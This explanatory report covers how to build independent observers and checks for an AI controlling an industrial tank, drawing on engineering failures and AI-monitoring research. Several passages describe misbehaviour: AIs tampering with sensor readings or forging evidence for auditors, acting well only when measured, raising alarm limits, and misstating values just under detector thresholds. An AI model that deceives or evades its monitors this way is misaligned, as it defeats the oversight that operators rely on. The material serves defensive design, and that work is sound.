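A reservoir failure in Missouri shows what happens when the error is in the sensor. The utility AmerenUE stored energy at its Taum Sauk plant by pumping water into a reservoir on a levelled mountaintop, then generated electricity as the water flowed back down. The reservoir had no spillway, so the pumps had to be stopped in time to prevent an overflow. On 14 December 2005, the pumps overfilled it. The embankment gave way, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes, destroying the home of a state park superintendent.

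Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, trace the false readings to the way AmerenUE had mounted its gauges a year earlier. The three consultants investigated for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses such plants. The gauges measured pressure, like the one in the tank, and hung inside plastic pipes near the bottom of the reservoir. AmerenUE had just installed a waterproof liner and did not want to drill through it, so it attached the pipes to two steel cables fixed only at the top and bottom. The fastenings failed, the pipes bowed sideways, and the gauges rose. For every foot a gauge rose, the software displayed a level a foot too low, because the gauge had a foot less water above it and the software still used its original position.

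AmerenUE had several warnings. On 27 September, with the display at 1,596 ft above sea level, employees climbed on a vehicle and saw water within four inches of the top of the wall. They removed one of the three gauges from the average because it disagreed with the other two, and added 0.4 ft to the result. According to an internal email, the rejected gauge was reading a foot higher than the others, which would have put it close to the level the employees saw. But according to the same email, the average rose when they removed the gauge, and removing a high reading should have lowered it. In early October, staff found the bowed pipes and lowered the pump shut-off settings by two feet "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls". They scheduled the repair for the spring, but their correction assumed a fixed error and the gauges kept moving.

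On the last morning, the final pump stopped at a displayed level of 1,593.7 ft, when the water was really about four feet higher.

| Elevation (ft) | What was there |
|---|---|
| 1,593.7 | Displayed level when the last pump stopped |
| 1,594.0 | Displayed level at which the software would have stopped that pump |
| 1,597.0 | Lowest point of the wall |
| 1,597.4 | Lower backup probe |
| About 1,597.7 | Upper backup probe, and the likely peak of the water |
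| 1,598.0 | Top of the wall beside the probes |

The backup probes were a separate system, and each would complete an electrical circuit when water touched it. AmerenUE originally set them at 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 ft, and either could stop the pumps. At those heights they would have done so well before the water reached the lowest part of the wall. By the day of the failure, both were higher than that part of the wall. FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) adds that programmers had changed the software after false alarms, so that the pumps would stop only if both probes stayed wet for 60 seconds.

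The probes triggered no alarm or shutdown on 14 December because they were in the wrong place and the logic required contact with both. When Hendron and colleagues had them tested afterwards, they worked in clear and muddy water, at different temperatures and with ice on them. Hendron and colleagues found nobody who could explain when or why the probes had moved. St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007) reported that the Missouri Highway Patrol later found that employees had raised them. Employees told the patrol that the water never touched the probes, but FERC estimated that it peaked above the lower probe. The plant's records don't show which account is right, because the software did not log contact with the lower probe.

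Calibration was also a problem. Before 2004, staff checked the water level against a painted scale attached to the wall, and both had sunk by about a foot. AmerenUE therefore believes it had been filling the reservoir to 1,595 ft when the scale showed 1,596. After installing new gauges and a correct scale, it kept the target of 1,596 ft, which reduced the safety margin from two feet to one. The new gauges had a stated accuracy of ±0.58 ft even when properly mounted. After the failure, Hendron and colleagues also learned that the software subtracted 9.38 ft from one gauge's reading and 2.4 ft from another's. Both corrections were about 1.5 ft larger than laboratory tests of the gauges justified. They may have compensated for gauges that hung higher than the design specified, but the calibration report did not explain them.

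This case does not fully support either side of the raw-signal dispute. A tap on the gauge wires would have delivered the same false level, because the error came from the gauges' position. Weiss is right, however, that fluctuations can reveal a bad sensor. The readings were erratic from August onwards, and on 13 December they jumped by as much as 1.75 ft from one minute to the next. The plant's ordinary system stored a reading every minute, so no special tap was needed to see this. All but one of the operators interviewed said they had noticed nothing unusual on their graphs.

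Securing the PLC against intruders would not have helped either, because there were none. Peterson's other proposal, comparing readings with the rest of the process, would have done better. At 23:20 on the final night both pumps were running, but the displayed level rose only about one foot in 20 minutes, when it should have risen about three. The system had no alarm for an implausible rate of change. The previous morning, a pressure gauge in the powerhouse, at the other end of the water tunnel, had shown a level 4.2 ft higher than the reservoir gauges did. The powerhouse gauge was less precise and was unreliable while the pumps ran, and its difference from the reservoir gauges varied with the season, but 4.2 ft was far more than the remaining margin.

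The ground truth at Taum Sauk is still an estimate. Investigators calculated a peak water level of 1,596.7 ft from the bend in the pipes, 1,597.4 ft from the moment the rise slowed, 1,597.6 ft from erosion below the wall and 1,597.9 ft from the powerhouse gauge. Hendron and colleagues discounted the lowest figure because the pipes had partly straightened before anyone measured them. They capped the peak at 1,597.7 ft because the upper probe, which later proved to work, had not stopped the pump.

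### When every sensor agrees

At Taum Sauk the errors were accidental, and some evidence of the true water level remained. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, a US nonprofit, describes a hypothetical case without such evidence. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras, sensors and machinery. Its actions are too complicated for the owners to follow, so they judge it by whether the camera still shows the diamond. One day the diamond disappears, but something in front of the camera produces a perfect image of it, and every reading is normal.

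In the story, the owners train the AI by rewarding it when the sensors indicate that the diamond is safe. The AI can earn that reward by protecting the diamond or by faking the sensor readings. If both work equally well, the reward does not favour protection, and for some threats deception may be easier. More sensors make deception harder, but the owners would still be rewarding readings rather than the diamond's safety. Similarly, an AI rewarded when the tank's gauge reads 2.00 m could keep the level at 2.00 m or shift the gauge's zero point.

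This is called *measurement tampering*, which means making the readings look right without bringing about the state they are meant to show. How much the thought experiment should worry a plant owner depends on what the AI has access to. The AI can interfere with the observer's gauge if it writes the gauge's software or sends instructions to the technicians who calibrate it, but not if it can only move the inlet valve.

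The report proposed solving this problem by looking inside the AI. To plan how to fool the camera, the AI would probably need to represent internally that the diamond was gone, and researchers might learn to read that representation. Two years later, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into an experiment in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*.

They built four data sets in which each example describes a situation and includes several yes-or-no measurements and a hidden correct answer. In the first, the vault is a list in a short Python program. A "robber" and a "protector" each run some code, and three checks then look for the diamond by testing the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, so the hardness check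 still passes. The other two checks pass because the protector has rewritten the shine and printing functions to always give the right output.

The other data sets are further from the vault:

- Stories about an AI with a profit target, in which some of the AIs plan to forge a bank website for the auditor instead of making money.
- Passages of text in which one edit can imitate the traces of another.
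- Programs that pass their tests but are wrong. For example, a function that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead, which gives the correct result for 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

The researchers gave their detectors a trusted set of simple examples, where the measurements were always right, and an untrusted set, where they were sometimes wrong. The detectors never saw the correct answers for the untrusted set. They had to separate real successes from fake ones when all the measurements were positive. The researchers scored them on the same scale as Advani's AI judges, where guessing scores 0.5.

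Several detectors looked for signs of tampering in the internal activity of a language model that had learned to predict the measurements. One of the best was trained to recognise cases where some checks passed and others failed, which probably indicated a failed attempt at tampering. The researchers hoped it would also recognise tampering that had fooled every check.

Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs, though the paper contradicts itself on whether they came close to a detector trained on the correct answers. The technique based on failed attempts did best on the stories but was far from perfect, and some baselines scored below 0.5. It also beat the baselines on the text passages. On the programs with tests, the simple baselines did better than the new techniques, and every method scored poorly.

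These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The largest model had about 7 billion parameters, and Roger and colleagues created the discrepancies themselves instead of training an AI to tamper. The "ground truth" for the stories and text passages was GPT-4's answer. Later work, such as *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, still looks for signals inside the AI. An outside observer cannot use those signals but can record when one sensor briefly disagrees with the others, which may be a trace of attempted tampering that did not fully succeed.

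### A real result with a wrong explanation

Even a perfect gauge can verify only claims about the quantity it measures. Suppose the AI reports, "I throttled the inlet to 0.4 m³ a minute, and the level has stopped rising." The observer's gauge confirms that the tank's level is steady. But the valve may be stuck at 0.5 m³ a minute, and the level may have stopped rising because a customer downstream increased the outflow from 0.4 to 0.5. The AI's explanation would then be false even though the level is steady, and the operators would discover this when the customer's demand returns to normal and the tank starts filling again.

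Automated laboratories have the same problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a stronger test of AI claims than software alone, because the experiments have to work in the physical world. The survey cites A-Lab, a robotic system that made dozens of inorganic compounds. Other scientists later questioned its identification of the crystal phases in its products. The robots had produced materials, but the claim that these were the intended compounds depended on how the system interpreted its measurements. The survey's sample of 24 systems mostly covers computational research, and the only system with an externally validated check inside its working loop predates LLM agents.

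In the tank, a flow meter on the inlet would disprove the AI's explanation. Without one, the operators could request an extra 0.05 m³ a minute through the inlet and watch the level. If the outflow stays constant, the level should start to rise by half a centimetre a minute, but if the valve is stuck, it will not move.

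## What makes an observer independent

A second instrument helps only if it keeps working when the first one goes wrong. At Taum Sauk, all three gauges hung from the same cables, so they went wrong together. The two backup probes were mounted separately and worked on a different principle, but the company's employees could move them and reportedly did.

An observer is *independent* of a controller to the extent that they don't share causes of error. If they share none, a fault in one doesn't change the probability of a fault in the other. Independence also depends on the type of fault. For example, if two pressure gauges with separate cables measure the level of liquid in a tank, a broken cable affects only one of them, but a drop in the liquid's density makes both readings too low.

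### What two systems can share

The table lists the main things a controller and an observer may have in common, with an example of each from the tank.

| Shared item | How one fault misleads both |
|---|---|
| Sensor | The observer reads the AI's own gauge, which has jammed at 2.00 m |
| Wiring | Both signals pass through one junction box, and damp weakens both |
| Power | The voltage of a common supply sags, and both gauges read low |
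| Clock | Both take the time from one server that runs ten minutes slow, so their records agree on the wrong time for a valve movement |
| Network | An intruder on the common network replaces both readings |
| Software | Both convert pressure to depth with the same wrong density |
| AI model family | The observer uses a related model to read the AI's reports, and it accepts the same bad inference |
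| Supplier | Both gauges come from a batch whose sensing elements drift |
| Maintenance staff | One technician calibrates both gauges with a rod that rests on sediment |
| Employer | A manager who wants no stoppages has both alarm limits raised |

A *common-cause failure* occurs when one cause disables or misleads several supposedly separate components. The faults need not begin at the same moment. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen quote a nuclear-industry definition covering fault states that exist at the same time, or within a short time of each other, because of a shared cause. If the technician with the badly placed rod calibrates the AI's gauge on Monday and the observer's on Thursday, the gauges disagree for three days and then both give the same wrong reading.

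Two common remedies are redundancy and diversity. *Redundancy* means adding copies, such as a second pressure gauge of the same type. It protects against faults that randomly affect one copy, like a cracked sensing element. *Diversity* means measuring by different principles, such as with a pressure gauge on the tank floor and a radar gauge in the roof that times an echo from the liquid's surface. If the liquid becomes 5 percent lighter while its level is 2.10 m, both pressure gauges will read 2.00 m, but the radar gauge will still read 2.10 m. Neither remedy guarantees independence. The radar and pressure gauges may share a power supply and a maintenance technician.

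### The beta factor

Reliability engineers put a number on shared causes with the *beta factor*, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. Suppose the tank's two gauges are each wrong 1 percent of the time. If their faults are independent, both are wrong together 1% × 1% = 0.01 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose that 5 percent of the failures have a common cause:

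- The common cause misleads both gauges 0.05 × 1% = 0.05 percent of the time.
- Their remaining faults coincide by chance (0.95 × 1%)² ≈ 0.009 percent of the time.
- Together that makes about 0.059 percent, or a little over five hours a year.

A small shared cause makes joint failure almost six times as frequent. Adding a third identical gauge hardly helps, because the shared cause affects all three, and they are still wrong together 0.050 percent of the time. Replacing one of the two gauges with a different type helps more. If that cuts β, the share of failures that come from a common cause, from 5 percent to 1 percent, joint failure falls to 0.02 percent.

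β is hard to estimate. According to exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 gives 0.5 to 5 percent for programmable electronics and 1 to 10 percent for field equipment such as sensors and valves. Field data suggest that even 10 percent can be too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and proposed a β of 15 percent for instruments that measure level, pressure, temperature and flow. The industry's handbook had assumed 6 percent. At 15 percent, the tank's two gauges would be wrong together for almost 14 hours a year.

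A plant owner cannot simply adopt that figure. Hauge and colleagues found no common-cause failures for some types of equipment on some installations, and far too many on others. They also counted failures among components of the same group, so an observer that uses a different kind of gauge should have fewer failures in common with the system it watches. Their third category of causes, after design and environment, covers operation, maintenance and modifications, including poor procedures and training. Better hardware would not have prevented the failures in that category.

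### What IEC 61511 requires

The process industry has to decide how much a safety system may share with the control system it protects against. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) required designers to show that common-cause failures between the two were rare enough for the protection the plant needed. They had to consider independence, diversity and physical separation, as well as practical questions such as whether the deposits that plug a relief valve could also plug the safety system's sensors.

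A control system that did not meet the safety standard had to be separate from the safety system, at least enough that it could not compromise the safety functions. The two could exchange operating data and even share a sensor or valve. But if a failure of the shared device would both upset the process and disable the protection, designers first had to show that the overall risk was acceptable. In the tank, a single gauge that both guides the AI and triggers the trip would be such a device. If it jams at 2.00 m, the AI lets the tank fill and the trip does not activate.

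The current edition keeps the qualification about extent. Ed Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis and has worked on the US committee for the standard since 1994, describes it as backpedalling in the same sentence that introduces separation. But he sees almost no reason to combine the systems completely. Everything in a combined system falls under the safety rules, so staff would need formal approval for each change of set point, which would be unworkable for an AI that issues a new one every few minutes.

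Between complete separation and complete combination there are several intermediate designs. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) distinguishes four:

- Air-gapped systems have separate networks, engineering computers and logic solvers, often from different suppliers.
- Interfaced systems add a simple data connection.
- Integrated systems keep separate logic solvers but put them on a common network, sometimes with one engineering computer for both.
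- Common systems run control and safety functions in the same logic solver.

Integrated systems were becoming more widespread in 2017, but common systems were still rare. The 61508 Association, an industry group, warns that in either design the same person or team may end up engineering, modifying and maintaining both the control and safety functions. It recommends separate teams, documents and test procedures, which a plant can have even if its hardware comes from one supplier.

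### Links that carry data one way

An observer cannot be fully air-gapped, because it needs the AI's reports to check them. A *one-way link*, or data diode, can deliver them without opening a channel back to the AI. A light source on the AI's side sends pulses through an optical fibre to the observer's side, which has only a light detector, so nothing can travel back, whatever the software on either computer does. A firewall offers weaker protection because it relies on software rules, which someone can get wrong or change.

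The AI can therefore send reports to the observer but cannot log in to it, query its gauge or use the link to learn when the observer takes a reading. The link also protects the plant, since an intruder who takes over the observer cannot send commands from it to the AI or the valves. However, the observer cannot acknowledge a report or request a lost one, so the sender has to number and repeat its reports to let the observer recognise a gap.

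A one-way link still carries whatever the AI's side sends through it. A malformed message might exploit a flaw in the program that receives it, and if the observer uses a language model to read reports, a report could contain instructions to that model. Both attacks are much harder if the receiver accepts only a time, a quantity and a value. The observer also needs occasional software updates and calibration. If staff bring these in on a portable drive that they also use on the AI's network, the drive creates the path that the link was meant to remove.

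The observer's alarms also need a route to the operators. A second one-way link can carry the alarms to a screen that the AI cannot write to. An observer with the power to trip the process needs its own wire to the shut-off valve.

### A car that recognised its test

In the Volkswagen emissions case, regulators had their own laboratories, instruments and staff, and still got misleading results. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software that the company installed in about 590,000 diesel vehicles sold in the United States. The software detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

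The discrepancy came to light when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, had West Virginia University measure emissions on the road. The university's engineers fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them over five routes. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that one car emitted nitrogen oxides at 15 to 35 times the US standard and another at 5 to 20 times. Both had been below the limit on the certification test in a California laboratory. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two as Volkswagens.

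Routine checks had missed the problem for years. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that manufacturers tested cars in use themselves and that EPA, the environmental regulator, tested only a few dozen a year. More such tests would not have helped, because the software would have detected them too. The laboratory's instruments measured emissions correctly, but only while the car's software was limiting them.

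The road measurements showed the excess emissions but not their cause. The third car mostly met the standard but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly rural roads, so a high reading alone did not prove cheating. Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem, and EPA found the code that detected tests only after further investigation.

The controller should not be able to tell when the observer is measuring it. If the observer took one reading a day at 14:00, an AI that knew the time could bring the tank to 2.00 m by then and let the level drift for the rest of the day. The AI might learn the time from traffic on a shared network or from a maintenance calendar showing the technician's visits. Continuous measurement is the simplest solution because it leaves no period unobserved. Where only occasional checks are practical, staff can make them at random times and keep the schedule out of any system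 the AI can read. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra more often suspected it was being tested, which suggests that this precaution is already worth taking.

### A safety system that intruders reached

In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia installed their own software, which security researchers named Triton, on the controllers of the plant's safety instrumented system. The controllers detected a fault and shut the process down, apparently because the intruders had made a mistake, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion. Without that mistake, the plant might have kept running with a safety system that the intruders could switch off.

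The safety system had its own controllers, but outsiders could still change what those controllers did. Separate hardware protects against a fault that spreads by accident, but it offers little protection against someone who can reprogram both systems.

The controller should have no means of writing to the observer, including its software, alarm limits, calibration constants and stored records. Even an AI with no wish to deceive might raise the observer's alarm limit if told to get rid of nuisance alarms, because that is the quickest way to do it. The risk is greatest where agents write control software, as they did in *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems*, and the same engineering computer loads programs into both the controller and the observer. The 61508 Association notes that shared engineering computers normally have access protection to prevent inadvertent changes to the safety system,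 but an AI with valid credentials for that computer could make changes without defeating that protection.

### Grading an audit's independence

If independence has degrees, an operator needs a way to state how independent an observer is. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose a protocol for doing this in audits of AI agents. It grades an audit from 0 to 3 on three separate scales: who controls the auditor, what technology the auditor shares with the audited agent (its "substrate"), and who could have altered the evidence without detection. They published the protocol in September 2026 and revised it after replies in October.

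| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared technology | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model family and version, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the agent cannot change but the operator or provider can |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | Different model family, supplier and tools | Signed logs with an outside witness, which nobody can rewrite unnoticed |
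| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared AI component, and a separate path for the data | Records from secure hardware that also guards against fabrication at the source |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's auditor who runs the agent's own model on the agent's own account of events gets a 3 for control but a 0 overall. An auditing system's technology grade cannot exceed 1 if the supplier will not disclose which model the system uses.

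Ghanem and Al-Bander developed the protocol for office work, and their main example is an agent that matches invoices to orders. The protocol also applies quite well to the tank. Suppose the observer has its own gauge and compares readings in ordinary code, but the plant's control department runs it and its log sits on a company server. It earns a 3 for technology and a 1 for both control and evidence, so its overall grade is 1. A better gauge would not raise that grade. If the code read the AI's gauge instead, the observer would also lose its 3 for technology, because even a checker without any AI inherits faults from a data path it shares.

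A high grade also does not indicate how much of the plant a record covers. A gauge that measures only up to 2 m will produce a genuine, properly signed reading of 2.00 m when the tank level is 2.60 m. The protocol therefore requires each important record to state whether the measurement was complete, what it covered and what it left out.

### Why a related model adds little

In its argument about shared technology, the protocol applies the beta factor to AI auditors. Suppose an agent misses 10 percent of faults, an auditor from the same model family also misses 10 percent, and 90 percent of the misses have a common cause. Out of 1,000 faults, the agent misses 100. An independent auditor with the same miss rate would catch 90 of those, but this one catches about 10. If the internal team running it reports 60 percent of what it finds, about six of the 100 reach anyone who can act on them. With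 a common-cause share of 46 percent, the value Ghanem and Al-Bander use for a model from another supplier, the auditor would catch about 51.

They assumed the 90 and 60 percent, and within the range they consider plausible, the six could be anything from two to 16. The 46 percent has some basis in measurement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth is

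*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured a *ρ* of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8.

Kohli tested older models on the kind of sentences people often disagree about. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same problem in stronger models when they had to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. As a result, the three models together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

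A change of supplier may help less than the protocol's grades imply. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture share more errors. However, Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Using a different type of model may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model. If auditing works like these judging tasks, the step from grade 1 to grade 2 for technology is smaller than Ghanem and Al-Bander assume.

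Auditors that share no components can still miss the same faults. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs written independently to one specification and found that the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. Theorists explain this by saying that some inputs are hard for everyone. The reason for shared failures affects whether adding auditors is worthwhile. In the protocol's model, every auditor of the same kind misses certain faults, so nine auditors with Kohli's level of correlation would all miss 4.6 percent of faults. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, showed that the same correlation is compatible with a model in which faults vary in difficulty, in which case nine auditors would all miss only 0.9 percent. Measurements on pairs of auditors cannot show which model is right.

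A check by a related model can still catch errors. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), a model analyzed the data, and a fresh copy of it disproved one of the analysis's central claims before the main experiment began. The researchers still used a model from another family to check two headline results, because copies of one model might overlook the same violations.

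For the tank, most of this matters only if the observer uses an AI to interpret written reports. Reading a pressure gauge and subtracting 2.00 m from 2.10 m don't require one.

### The case against separating everything

Each form of separation costs money. Prew, in *Integrated but separate*, recalls that owners of older plants had to buy two complete systems, one for control and one for safety. Prew was writing for ABB, which sells a combined system, but the expense is real. Peterson raised the same objection to a second network for sensors. Using two types of gauge also requires two sets of spare parts and two kinds of training.

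There is also a technical argument for combining control and safety systems in one product. When the two come from different suppliers, buyers tend to assume they share no weaknesses. A supplier that combines them has to address common causes of failure explicitly, usually by building in different hardware or software, and an outside body certifies the result. The 61508 Association makes this point but adds that cybersecurity risks grow with integration. Those risks carry more weight when an AI controller can reach the engineering tools.

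More equipment also means more faults for operators to deal with. If two gauges are each wrong 1 percent of the time, and their faults are independent, at least one is wrong about 2 percent of the time. Operators also need a rule for deciding which gauge to believe when the two disagree, such as adding a third and going with the majority.

A second check can make the accepted reports less reliable if it misses the same false reports as the first. Suppose the AI files 1,000 reports, of which 100 are false. The first check catches 90 of the false reports and accepts all 900 true ones, so 10 of the 910 accepted reports are false, or 1.10 percent. The second check misses the same 10 and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the true reports. Of the 865 reports that pass both checks, 10 are false, or 1.16 percent, and the operators have 45 false alarms to investigate. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who credit this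 result to Toeda, acknowledge that their model counts only missed faults, so more auditing always appears better under it.

Their model is more useful for deciding which kind of separation to pay for first. In the model, an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family on tamper-evident records finds 8.9 percent of missed faults in the worst case. An internal team with separate technology and the strongest records finds 51.6 percent, or 30.6 percent on less favourable assumptions about that technology. On those figures, a plant owner should give the observer its own gauge and a protected log before paying to put it under the control of a rival or a regulator.

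## Comparing reports with measurements

To check a claim in a report, an observer with its own gauge works out what the gauge should show if the claim is true and subtracts that from the actual reading. The observer then tests whether the difference, which engineers call a *residual*, is larger than ordinary error would explain.

A level reported by the AI is already a prediction of what the observer's gauge should show, but if the AI reports an action, the observer first has to calculate how it would change the level. The table gives the predictions for three claims about the tank. The tank's level was 2.00 m at 14:00, and the observer's gauge shows 2.10 m at 14:10.

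| Claim | What the gauge should show at 14:10 | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| The level is 2.00 m | 2.00 m | 10 cm |
| The AI throttled the inlet to 0.4 m³ a minute at 14:00 | 2.00 m | 10 cm |
| The AI closed the inlet at 14:00 | 1.60 m | 50 cm |

If the inlet were closed, with 0.4 m³ flowing out each minute, the level would fall by 4 cm a minute. It rises by 1 cm instead, so the residual is 5 cm after one minute. For the claim about throttling, the residual after one minute is only 1 cm, so the observer needs longer to refute it. Nobody can refute a claim like "the tank is under control", because no particular reading follows from it. Owners who want checkable reports must require the AI to state a quantity, a value and a time.

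### Predicting the next reading

For most plants, the usual starting point is a linear model:

*x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)*

*y(k) = C x(k)*

*k* counts the readings, which are taken once a minute in the tank. As before, *x* is the state of the plant, *u* is the controller's action, and *y* is what the sensors should show. *A* describes how the present state carries over to the next reading, *B* describes how much each action changes the state, and *C* describes how the state determines what the sensors should show.

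In the tank, *x* is the level in metres and *u* consists of the two flows. *A* is 1, because the liquid stays where it is unless something flows in or out. *B* is 0.1 for the inflow and −0.1 for the outflow, since a cubic metre changes the level by 10 cm. *C* is 1 if the gauge displays metres. (For a gauge that displays pressure in kilopascals, it would be about 9.8 if the liquid is water.) If the AI says it has closed the inlet, the predicted level after a minute is

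2.00 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 1.96 m.

The gauge shows 2.01 m, so the residual is 5 cm. In a larger plant, *x*, *u* and *y* are lists of numbers, and *A*, *B* and *C* are tables.

Engineers take the numbers in the model from physics or fit them to past data. Either way, a linear model is usually accurate only near the conditions it was made for. If the tank drained by gravity, the outflow would drop from 0.4 m³ a minute at a level of 2 m to about 0.28 at 1 m. A model that still used 0.4 would produce a false residual of 1.2 cm a minute.

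Security researchers normally set *u* to the command that the controller sent. An observer that checks reports sets it to the action that the AI claims it took. If the observer also has access to the real commands, it can calculate both residuals and compare them. Suppose the AI says it closed the inlet but sent no command. The residual is then 5 cm for the claimed action and zero for the actual commands. If the AI did send the command but the valve stuck, both residuals are 5 cm.

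Some models leave out *u* and predict the next reading from earlier readings alone. They are useless for checking this claim because the level rose by 1 cm a minute both before and after the AI claimed to close the inlet, so the later readings match a prediction that extrapolates the earlier trend.

The observer must also choose where each prediction starts. If it starts from the last measured level, a slow error such as a change in density nearly cancels out, because it affects both readings almost equally. A lasting shift cancels out after the first reading, so a gauge that slips by 10 cm produces one large residual and then none. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, found this weakness in a detector that scores only how fast readings change. When Blakely shifted some readings from a real plant by a constant amount, that detector did no better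 than guessing, while the best conventional detector flagged nearly every shifted reading. The remedy is to also compare the measured level with the level the AI reports.

With several instruments, the observer can combine the residuals by dividing each one by its normal size, squaring the results and adding them. For example, a level residual of 0.9 cm where 0.3 is normal contributes 9, and a flow residual of 0.02 m³ a minute where 0.01 is normal contributes 4, for a total of 13. If the two instruments' errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve, the total would exceed 13 by chance about once in 665 readings. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this score that also allows for instruments whose errors tend to rise and fall together.

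### Single readings and running sums

Even a true report leaves a small residual. Suppose the tank's gauge averages out the ripples within each minute, and the normal residual from one minute to the next is about 0.3 cm. The simplest test raises an alarm whenever a residual exceeds a threshold, say 1.5 cm. It checks each residual separately, without taking earlier ones into account.

Suppose the AI reports that it has throttled the inlet to 0.40 m³ a minute, but the valve stops closing at 0.49. If the report were true, the level would hold steady, but it rises by 0.9 cm a minute. The residual stays below 1.5 cm, so the test raises no alarm, and after 56 minutes the liquid reaches the float switch at 2.5 m.

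A test with memory adds the residuals up. The best known is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM:

*S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − δ)*.

Here *r* is the residual and *δ* is an allowance for normal error, which the test subtracts at every reading. The test raises an alarm when the sum *S* exceeds a limit, then resets *S* to zero. With an allowance of 0.5 cm and a limit of 3 cm, a steady residual of 0.9 cm adds 0.4 cm to the sum at each reading. The sum is 2.8 cm after seven readings and 3.2 cm after eight, which triggers the alarm. Normal residuals of 0.3 cm are smaller than the allowance, so they reduce the sum until it reaches zero.

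| Steady residual | What could cause it | Threshold of 1.5 cm | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | AI reports the inlet closed, but it is fully open | First reading | First reading |
| 1 cm | AI reports throttling to 0.40, but the valve has not moved | Never | Seventh reading |
| 0.9 cm | Valve stops at 0.49 | Never | Eighth reading |
| 0.6 cm | Valve stops at 0.46 | Never | 31st reading |
| 0.4 cm | Valve stops at 0.44 | Never | Never |

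The allowance also limits how much an AI that knew the settings could misstate without being detected. Under the single-reading test, it could misstate the change in level by almost 1.5 cm every minute, or 90 cm in an hour. Under the running sum, it could misstate the change by 3.5 cm once, which would use up the whole limit, and then by only 0.5 cm a minute, for a total of 33 cm in an hour. That is still a lot of liquid, which is another reason to compare the reported and measured levels directly.

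### Judging a test by the harm it allows

The fullest comparison of these tests is *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016), which NIST commissioned from university researchers. It reviews earlier work from control theory, power engineering and computer security. Most of that work used tests without memory, and few of the results were comparable because each group measured success differently.

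They first asked which parts of the control loop a monitor has to rely on. They assumed the monitor sits next to the field devices and reads the signals passing between sensors, controller and actuators.

| Trusted parts | Can the monitor detect tampering with the rest? |
|---|---|
| Controller only | No, because false readings can hide false actions |
| Actuators only | No, because false readings can justify bad commands |
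| Sensors only | Yes, except in some plants with unusual dynamics |
| Any two of the three | Yes |

The first row doesn't help because the AI controller is the component in doubt. The third row is the strongest argument for spending money on a separate gauge, because the sensor is the only component whose trustworthiness is generally enough on its own.

Where the monitor is connected also matters. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges, made a PLC send them harmful commands while reporting normal values to the control room. A monitor on the control-room network would have received the same false values as the operators.

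Urbina and colleagues then proposed a new way to score detectors. Researchers usually report the share of attacks they detect, but they also design the attacks, so the result can range from 100 percent for crude attacks to zero for attacks that stay just below the alarm threshold. The new score consists of the greatest deviation an attacker can cause without an alarm and the average time between false alarms. A plant owner can use it to see how much more harm an undetected attack could do if the detector were set to raise fewer false alarms.

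The score was applied in three settings, each with a different weakness. A working testbed allows real attacks, but not ones that would wreck the equipment. Recorded data from an operating plant give realistic false alarms, but nobody can attack the plant as a test. A simulation allows any attack, but its false alarms are less realistic.

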